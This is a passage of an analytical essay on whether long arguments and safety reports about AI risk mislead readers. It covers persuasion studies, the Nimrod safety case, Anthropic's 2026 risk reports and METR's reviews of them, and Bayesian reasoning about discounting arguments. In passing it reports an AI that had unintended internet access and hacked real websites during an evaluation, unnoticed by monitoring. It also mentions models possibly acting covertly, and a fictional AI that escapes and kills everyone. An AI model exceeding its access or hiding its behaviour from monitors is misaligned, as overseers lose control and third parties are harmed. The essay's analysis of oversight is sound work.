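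| 89 people at Harvard | About an hour of talk and discussion | Mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| 11 sceptics | 80 hours of work (median) | Median from 0.10% to 0.12% |
| 11 concerned participants | 31 hours of work (median) | Median from 25% to 20% |

We can't infer such a pattern from these studies, because the participants differed as well as the hours spent. The Harvard audience had come to hear about the danger, while Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics because they doubted it. A sceptic who doubled an estimate of 0.1% would raise it by only 0.1 percentage points, a change too small to notice in the other studies' averages. The outcomes also differed. A permanent loss of power to AI would have counted at Harvard, but it would have counted in the institute's project only if humanity also died out or collapsed beyond recovery. The longest exercise also gave people strong arguments on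 both sides, which may have cancelled out.

The newcomers' response at Harvard doesn't show that length impresses people who know little about a subject, although other research suggests it does. Everyone heard the same hour-long session, so the effect of length couldn't be measured, and the newcomers may have responded as they did because they had the most to learn.

A randomised test of a short and a padded version needn't be very large. Let σ be the standard deviation of the changes in people's estimates, and δ the difference between the versions that the researchers hope to detect. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, they need about

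16 × σ² / δ²

people per version. The Harvard results imply a σ of very roughly 13 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would then take about 300 people per version, and detecting one of 1.3 points, the whole average effect of AI Impacts' arguments, would take about 1,600. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion were many times larger, so either number is well within reach.

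A test of length would need to take more care than usual over how people give their answers. In AI Impacts' polls, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, and changed their answers much more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risks were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds (one in so many) instead of a percentage. Many people evidently don't have a particular number in mind, so both groups would have to answer in exactly the same format. A third group could read an irrelevant text, like the one about music, to show how much estimates change just because people answer twice.

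Testing a reassuring argument alongside a warning would also help. Apart from the forecasting projects and one small poll, these studies used only material meant to make people more worried. If padding a warning raised people's risk estimates and padding a reassurance lowered them, length would be making both arguments more persuasive. If padding raised estimates in both cases, the likelier explanation would be that people had spent longer thinking about catastrophe. The experiment would need about 1,200 people, 300 for each of the four texts.

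## Can long safety reports and machine-written papers mislead expert readers?

Long safety reports and machine-written papers can mislead expert readers, but the documented cases rarely show that length was the cause. British officials accepted a long safety case for an aircraft that later caught fire in mid-air. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to revise one verdict in a long report on its own AI because it had overlooked a fault. Most of the evidence on machine-written text concerns short texts, where the problems are higher scores and missing caveats.

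Regulators, outside evaluators and peer reviewers read technical documents on behalf of everyone else, but few of them can check every step. At two minutes a page, a 186-page report takes more than six hours to read, not counting time spent looking up sources. Padding can sway experts too. At NeurIPS, reviewers in the field gave higher marks to padded peer reviews.

### The Nimrod safety case

In engineering, a safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government inquiry, describes how BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a year or two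 earlier, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The inquiry found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that about 40% of the risks had no proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

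Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. He thought they were too long and repetitive, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or give the report a "thud factor". He also complained that they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which is one way length can do harm. Suppose a safety case gives one page to each of 100 hazards, only one of them fatal. An official who has time to read 20 pages, chosen at random, has only a 20% chance of reading about the fatal one. If the ten gravest hazards came first, an official who started at the beginning would almost certainly read about it, provided the writers had recognised it as grave.

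Nobody knows whether a shorter safety case would have saved the Nimrod. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, explains the missed danger at least as well as the document's length does. According to the inquiry's summary, quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and people who believed that could have missed the danger in a ten-page safety case too.

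Haddon-Cave thought the form of a safety case encourages this bias, because the people writing it set out to show that a system is safe instead of asking how it might not be. He was wary of diagrams that put "the system is safe" at the top and connect it to the supporting evidence below. Some he had seen were yards long, and he warned that complexity is falsely reassuring. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work he recommended, had similarly said that the number of boxes in such a diagram does not indicate how good the argument is.

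Lord Cullen had heard related complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. These conclusions deserve weight because they come from investigators and engineers who had seen many safety cases. But they are based on failures, and a long safety case that worked would not have prompted an inquiry.

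### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now publishes something close to a safety case for its AI. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 100 pages and covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. Anthropic also publishes a system card assessing each new model's abilities. The risk reports also cover models that only staff can use, as well as safeguards, and give each risk an overall rating. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August edition has 186 pages, and Anthropic publishes a new one every three to six months.

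In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the section on misalignment runs from page 17 to past page 80. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The core of the section is eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims each. All eight are reasons to think that the risk is low or that the analysis is good enough, the pattern that worried Haddon-Cave. But Anthropic also lists four ways it could be wrong, including that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

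The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through these claims one at a time. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds, depending on whether the company already knows about it and how widely it shows up in a model's behaviour. For each kind,

risk = (chance that it occurs) × (harm expected if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent).

Mowshowitz agreed that this is true by definition but didn't know how anyone would measure the terms. He also objected to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if a model has widespread misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. He argued that if the company has failed to detect the problem, it has probably failed to guard against it too.

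Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 5% chance of such undetected misalignment and that the safeguards normally fail 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that both go wrong. But if the misalignment went undetected because the model hides its behaviour well, the safeguards might fail 90% of the time, which raises the chance to 4.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its claims would fail together if its models had strong covert abilities. A reader who counts eight separate reasons for reassurance may overlook how much they depend on one another.

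Mowshowitz found some claims hard for an outsider to evaluate, especially those based on Anthropic's experience training models. He could answer others with facts from elsewhere. In reply to the argument that monitoring would catch a badly behaved model, he pointed out that during one evaluation Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

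He was still glad to have the report. Almost all of its material was new to him, some of it was alarming, and the company didn't have to disclose it. The 186 pages were hard work, but they weren't padding, and a shorter report might have left out the parts he could criticise.

No reader could have found the clearest fault in these reports. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, which listed such filters among its main protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since revised that rating, a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls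 a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Officials could have found the Nimrod's unresolved risks, but Anthropic itself didn't know about this gap, so neither a shorter report nor a more careful reader would have helped.

### What an outside reader with access found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its harshest criticism was of a short argument. In February, Anthropic wrote about 45 pages on sabotage and only five on the risk that its models could automate research. METR (2026) concluded that those five pages did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of that risk as "very low". Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey about how people used its models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests.

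A separate report on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran to 53 pages, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). METR judged that report more favorably. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear and suggested further analysis in some places. Two documents on different subjects can't show that longer reports are better, but in both cases METR asked Anthropic for more evidence or analysis, which would probably have made the reports longer.

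The August dispute was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had caused a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling.

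The private version was less definite, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but a member of the public who read that the speed-up was less than double could easily have assumed it was well below that.

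In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it.

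In this documented case, a public report gave a more reassuring impression than the private evidence justified. The misleading part was a single phrase, so this isn't a case of length bias. Even someone who read all 186 public pages would not have seen the private estimate. The report's length might have made matters worse if readers assumed that such a thorough report must contain everything important, but nobody has tested whether they did.

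Readers of METR's own work have a similar problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Reviewers' access also varies. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so readers need to know what an outside reviewer could see as well as what the reviewer concluded.

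### Machine-written reviews and summaries

Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied peer reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Using software that detects AI-written text, they estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI assistance. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score 53.4% of the time.

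The difference is small, but it may have affected decisions. Among borderline papers, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. AI assistance wasn't assigned at random, though. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users received better papers, but reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway, or know less about the subject. The results also don't show that the conference accepted worse papers, since reviewers who didn't use AI may have been too harsh.

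Russo and colleagues' result is about the scores reviewers gave. Those scores could be higher even if the reviews were short, so the result isn't evidence of length bias.

Machine-written text can also seem more credible as it gets shorter. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a language model a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and told it to share the important parts with another AI. Another copy of the model then did the same with the result, and this continued for 100 steps. They repeated the whole process 100 times and tracked 26 details from the article.

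On average, only 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to remain, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase, tended to disappear. Asking the model to present the final version to a human reader did not restore the lost details.

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran similar tests with other kinds of text, such as political arguments, and asked people to read either the originals or versions that had been through 100 processing steps. Readers rated the processed versions as more credible and polished but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them. The processed texts gained credibility even though they had lost much of the support for their claims, the opposite of what we would expect if only length impressed readers.

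Hardly anyone will read a text that has passed through 100 models, and the instruction to share only the important parts made some loss of information inevitable. The readers also weren't experts evaluating a technical report. Still, a busy official may well ask a model to summarise a 186-page risk report, and the caveats are likely to be among the first things it leaves out. This concern is plausible, but the harm hasn't been documented.

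People drop caveats as well. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but according to Brinsa they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) was that the company is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, which leaves out both the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

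### When a detailed text takes no effort

Experts sometimes judge a document partly by the work that seems to have gone into it. This is reasonable if careful people are more willing or able to do that work. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described the general idea that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what happens to such a signal when language models make writing easy. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply for short projects with a written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it.

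Before language models were widely available, workers who put more effort into an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Tailoring therefore helped employers judge whom to hire. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250.

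After language models became available, employers were much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort on average.

A long report on AI risk can lose its value as a signal of care in the same way. Suppose 100 careful analysts and 100 careless ones each consider writing a detailed, well-organised report. If it takes weeks, 60 careful analysts and 12 careless ones write one, so 60 of the 72 reports (83%) come from careful people. If a model can draft it in an afternoon, perhaps 90 careful analysts and 75 careless ones produce one. The careful share then falls to 90 of 165 (55%), although the reports may look the same. Officials who run public consultations could face this problem with detailed submissions.

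The comparison is limited because Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring, not length, and job proposals are short. Experts can also test an argument about AI risk directly, at least in part, whereas employers have to hire someone before seeing their work.

Their results also suggest that the greater harm may come after readers adapt. Once tailored proposals meant nothing, employers stopped paying extra for them, and good workers lost a way to stand out. To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market with no written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. If something similar happened in the debate over AI risk, regulators might respond to long machine-written reports by ignoring long reports in general, including those that people had written with care.

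## Should a long argument about AI risk be discounted?

A long argument about AI risk should be discounted to some extent. Even a persuasive one is weak evidence for its conclusion if someone could have written an equally persuasive argument for the opposite conclusion. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust the feeling of being persuaded, whether by a warning or a reassurance. They should still consider the premises, because they can check some of them.

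### Why ignore a convincing argument?

When he was young, the blogger Scott Alexander read books of pseudohistory, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and thought they were obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and after that the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other crackpots, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

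Alexander told this story in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay he later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Someone with epistemic learned helplessness has given up judging certain arguments on their merits. Alexander reasoned that if false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, so he should keep the opinion he started with. He thought most people were right to do this with any belief that sounds weird, since otherwise a clever politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He still trusted his own reasoning, except about notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about.

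The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a related policy in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that someone who knows a claim is true can often keep believing it even if they find no flaw in a counterargument, because the best explanation may be that someone clever has built a misleading argument. He considers this modest because it admits that anyone can miss a flaw. But the policy protects only what a person already knows. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so neither side can use the policy to dismiss the other.

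Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, applied Alexander's idea to AI in his 2016 Zagreb talk *Superintelligence*. He asked the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. On what he calls the inside view, you judge their arguments, and after an hour they might persuade you. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thought that fear of superintelligence looked bad on both views. He didn't want people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning" to have much influence.

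### What is a persuasive text worth?

Alexander's reasoning is an extreme case of a more general calculation. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then finds a long, persuasive argument for it. How much the reader's belief should change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often true claims have such arguments divided by how often false claims do.

If a persuasive case exists 90% of the time when a claim like this is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the new probability is

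(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

Now suppose a tool, such as a language model, can produce an equally persuasive case for a false claim 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.81, or about 11%.

| Persuasive case exists if the claim is true | Persuasive case exists if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
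| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% (no change) |

Alexander's experience with ancient history belongs in the last row. The percentages are invented, but language models have probably moved many subjects towards that row. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models argued for whichever political position the researchers assigned. A long text is also weaker evidence of effort than it used to be.

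The calculation uses only the fact that a persuasive text exists, and a reader who checks something in the text has more evidence. Suppose the tool has written the case, so the reader gives the claim an 11% chance of being true. The reader then looks up a fact that the argument depends on. There is a 60% chance that the fact is correct if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if the claim is false. If the fact is correct, the probability of the claim rises to about 27%. The discount therefore applies to how convincing the text seems, and checking can still justify a large change of mind.

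The effect of discounting a long argument also depends on where readers started, because those who discount it stay close to their earlier opinions. If the sceptics and the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project ignored every long argument, their median estimates would still differ by a factor of 250. The audience at the Harvard talk, who began at about 50%, would stay very worried.

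### Which arguments get found

A false claim is more likely to have a persuasive case behind it when more people are looking for one. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, gave this as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of AI risk. He saw a small, intelligent community that had spent years developing arguments for the danger, and no community that had put as much effort into arguments against it. People who hear about AI risk and think it is nonsense usually move on to other things.

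Suppose each person who searches has a 3% chance of finding a convincing argument for a false conclusion. If 100 people search, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If five people search, it is about 14%. A convincing argument for the false conclusion would therefore be much less surprising from the larger group.

The audience for a long argument also becomes more selected as people drop out. Suppose 1,000 people start on a five-step argument, and 20% of those remaining reject each step and leave. Only 328 accept the conclusion, even though 80% of the people who considered each step agreed with it. Whether or not the conclusion is true, those 328 can truthfully tell each sceptic that most people who examined the sceptic's objection rejected it. With ten steps, only 107 would remain, and they could say the same.

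Sempere also distrusted the social setting. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI-risk organisations are based, often become more worried about AI. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people and was uneasy about how receptive they became to strange ideas away from their normal lives. He noted that isolation makes people more open to false beliefs as well as true ones.

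His forecasting colleagues compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where believers have answers to all the common objections and few opponents have studied those answers. But one of them pointed out that similar resources once existed for defending evolution against creationism, and evolution is true. This kind of selection makes a one-sided set of arguments less impressive, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

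The imbalance can also favour reassuring claims. An AI company has a financial reason to look for evidence that its products are safe, and all eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report were reassuring. Sempere's argument gives readers the same reason to be cautious about such a report.

### Chains of reasoning and how far to trust them

Sempere's other main worry was chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. His example is Georgism, the idea that governments should get all their revenue from a tax on the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so the tax can't reduce it and shouldn't distort anyone's decisions. Each step sounds right, and many people have found the reasoning convincing, but "land value" is imprecise in practice. Someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that could introduce inefficiency.

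Arguments about AI risk rely on concepts such as "intelligence" and "goals", which may be at least as slippery. Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the systems of the next few decades, since a danger that is overwhelming in such an AI may first appear in a mild form that people can handle. He put the chance of AI doom at around 10%, and thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

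Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a more general distinction between two ways of reasoning in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person works through one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person draws on several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar ideas, and limits how much any uncertain perspective can influence the conclusion.

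Karnofsky compared two imaginary charities, one that vaccinates children and one that does research that might help humanity colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces the estimates to allow for doubts. The vaccine charity's estimate falls by half twice, leaving a quarter of it. The space charity's falls by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to achieve when the calculation includes all the people who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker would not choose between the charities on the basis of such an uncertain estimate alone.

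Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions, but he didn't claim it led to more accurate beliefs. A cluster thinker can refuse to act on an uncertain argument without deciding that its conclusion is improbable, so anyone who cites this approach as evidence that the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny has misunderstood it. He also didn't want people to ignore long arguments. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions visible and produces ideas that common sense would reject. He had been too dismissive of several such arguments himself, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he had underestimated how much work had gone into them. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics read his later essays on AI, among other material.

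In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks people argue themselves into worrying about AI and become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future. Destroying things is easier than creating them, he says, so it is easy to describe a path to disaster and hard to explain how everything will hold together. He advises particular caution about "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

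Eight weeks of argument in Rosenberg and colleagues' project didn't make either side clearly more worried, which is evidence against the idea that long discussion reliably makes people pessimistic. It is still plausible that it does so for people who talk mainly about how things could go wrong.

Cowen's alternative is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, but many unlikely scenarios can still add up to a substantial risk. He also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He writes that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a technology like AI, yet he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably and recommends going ahead. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* also objected that an engineer may be able to predict that a particular nuclear power plant design will melt down without knowing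 anything about the long-term effects of nuclear power.

### What a blanket discount gets wrong

Alexander acknowledged that if everyone ignored strange arguments, nobody would act on the true ones. He wrote that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong. Sempere similarly worried that his doubts about how arguments spread might have left him unable to learn from any argument, and thought he might have to rely on seeing whose predictions about AI came true.

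Alexander could defer to professors of archaeology, who broadly agreed that Velikovsky was wrong. There is no such agreement about AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction due to AI at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate, so readers who want to defer still have to choose whom to trust. The AI experts' estimate also shows that they took the risk more seriously than experts take a crackpot theory.

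Cegłowski's talk contains a good example of a strange warning that deserved a technical answer. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They analysed the nuclear reactions and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski argued that they could trust their answer because they understood the physics, whereas nobody understands minds that well. This is a fair criticism of confident warnings about AI, but it would have been a mistake for the physicists to skip the analysis because the idea sounded absurd.

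Some subjects also need long explanations. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner argued that a strong argument should fit into a sentence or two, because every extra detail is another chance to be wrong. His example was the claim that nuclear power is expensive only because regulators require it to be "as safe as possible". He then listed questions it would raise, such as how much of the cost comes from regulation and whether any country builds reactors more cheaply. The answers would take many pages and contain most of the support for his claim.

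A commenter called RobertM replied that the length of an argument depends largely on what the reader already accepts. An argument that takes one paragraph for a specialist may take a chapter for a newcomer. RobertM also pointed out that many details only clarify what the writer means, so the conclusion can still hold if they are false. A second commenter added that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make an argument any more likely to be right. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen recalls setting aside a few weeks to settle the question for himself and needing several months, an experience typical of people who try this.

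Dismissals can mislead people too, and some are long but made up of short arguments. Cegłowski's 45-minute talk contains 11 objections to the idea of dangerous superintelligence and 10 more about the people who believe in it. One is that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control, because Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. The example is funny and easy to remember, but humans do generally control cats. Cegłowski also told a story about a joke-telling robot that becomes so funny that everyone dies laughing. He explained that it was a caricature of Nick Bostrom's argument, meant to "vaccinate" the audience against it, which a caricature can do whether the argument is good or bad.

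The same is true of criticisms about where a belief came from. Cegłowski called fear of superintelligence a religion, with a god and a promise of immortality. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a scholarly critique of speculation about AI, attributes the field's bold predictions partly to vague core assumptions and to opportunism. Both may be right about the people they describe. Such facts help readers judge how easily a false argument could have spread, which affects the likelihood ratio, but they don't show that a premise is false. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, sensibly separates whether the core idea is right from how people discuss it.

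### Evidence from current AI systems

In a 2016 talk, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", partly because it was beyond the reach of experiment "given our current technology". That was a reasonable complaint at the time. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk and repeated the line, but left out "given our current technology". By then, researchers were running experiments on some of the premises.

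Some of the talk's other claims have held up better than others. Cegłowski argued that the AI of 2016 improved because people fed it more data, and that it had no part it could keep adjusting to make itself better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research. This supports the premise that AI can help improve AI, though it doesn't show that the process will run out of control. But Cegłowski was right to expect progress to come from training neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Sempere noted that many of the early warnings imagined quite different machines, such as idealised reasoners that maximise a fixed goal, and he wasn't sure which of the old concerns still applied.

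Grace's list of gaps in the case for catastrophe is useful because it describes, for each gap, what the world would look like if the gap mattered. One question was whether advanced AI would pursue goals at all. Grace suggested in 2022 that if it didn't need to, customers might mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as text into images, and companies could easily avoid building anything more. This is much less reassuring now, because developers build agents on purpose. During one evaluation, Anthropic's AI hacked real websites in three incidents.

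But Grace also described a world with many goal-directed systems that each do something limited, such as trading shares or directing traffic, without trying to control everything else. Today's agents look more like these than like the single-minded maximisers in older arguments. This is only mildly reassuring, because the warnings are mostly about more capable systems.

The evidence on values is also mixed. Yudkowsky argued that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the future. Grace compared this to drawing a face. A child who draws from memory may forget the nose, but a model trained on many photographs almost never does. Current language models can usually describe what people want in some detail, which counts against stories about a genie that takes every request too literally. But a model that understands human values may still not act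 on them. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models are better at acting covertly than it believes, and good behaviour in tests can't rule this out.

### The same discount for both sides

A commenter on *Against AI as an existential risk*, a collection of sceptical arguments, pointed out that the essay has a section on the failure of long-winded arguments but is 5,000 words long. The commenter also showed that either side can use the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes a claim look doubtful by splitting it into many conditions. A forecast of rain can be split into a separate condition for each house on a street, and so can a forecast of dry weather. Similarly, a good outcome from AI requires people to learn to direct it, manage its politics and avoid fatal bugs.

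Two long works from 2025 make good test cases. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose the goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would have goals of its own and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt development of such systems worldwide.

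In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. That leaves time for familiar safeguards, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, and would rather make society more resilient than impose drastic restrictions.

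| Reason for a discount | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 60,000 words | About 20,000 words |
| Imprecise concept | What an AI "wants" | What makes a technology "normal" |
| Step that nobody can test yet | A misaligned superhuman AI would defeat humanity | Ordinary safeguards would keep working as AI becomes far more capable |
| Selection of arguments | Both authors had warned about AI for years | Both authors had criticised AI hype for years |
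| Vivid material that proves little | The story of Sable | Comparisons with earlier technologies |

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe and gives each work a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its own side. Reading only the book should move the estimate to 25%, and reading only the essay should move it to about 4%. Reading both should return it to 10%, if the two ratios are independent. A reader who discounts the book for being long and clever but accepts the essay will end up at about 4% without finding any fault in the book.

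Some people apply the rule more evenly. Zoellner ignored long lists of warnings partly because anyone could write an equally long list of reasons for optimism. He started from a betting market's 13% estimate and counted the short, weak arguments for doom as one bit of evidence in total, which he thought would raise the estimate to 30%. One bit doubles the odds, so the correct figure is about 23%. A commenter replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete, which makes the starting point very important. The commenter started from about 50% because no species has ever built something smarter than itself. Neither starting point comes from strong evidence, and discounting arguments doesn't help readers choose between them.

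### Which arguments survive

The best-supported warning is fairly modest. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people, they use AI to speed up the work, and they can't yet verify what goals their models have. Readers can confirm most of this from the companies' own statements, and the warning doesn't depend on a story or a precise definition of intelligence. It is a reason to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. The further claim that a superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone is much less well supported, because it depends on confident predictions about systems nobody has observed.

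Grace's reassuring point about degree holds up. People already live with others whose values differ from their own, so an AI doesn't have to match human values perfectly for the outcome to be acceptable. Anyone arguing for doom has to show that the mismatch will be too large, and nobody knows how large is too large. The Lawfare review's three open questions about the book also hold up, since they are grounds for uncertainty rather than for concluding that AI is safe.

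Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is partly right. Even if research inside a company speeds up, hospitals and power grids may still take years to change. But slow adoption offers little protection against harm that a system causes before it is widely used, and Anthropic's AI hacked those websites during an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that drastic measures are unnecessary depends on how future safeguards will perform, which is as hard to predict as the behaviour of future AI. The claims that AI risk is a religion, or too strange to be true, add very little.

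These arguments count against near-certainty on either side, but they allow a wide range of probabilities. Much of the disagreement about policy is therefore about what would be lost under each policy. Bostrom, quoted in *Against Doom and Pause AI*, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone alive will die anyway and AI might bring large benefits. The slogan leaves out the difference between people dying one by one and humanity ending, but the benefits he wants to weigh do matter.

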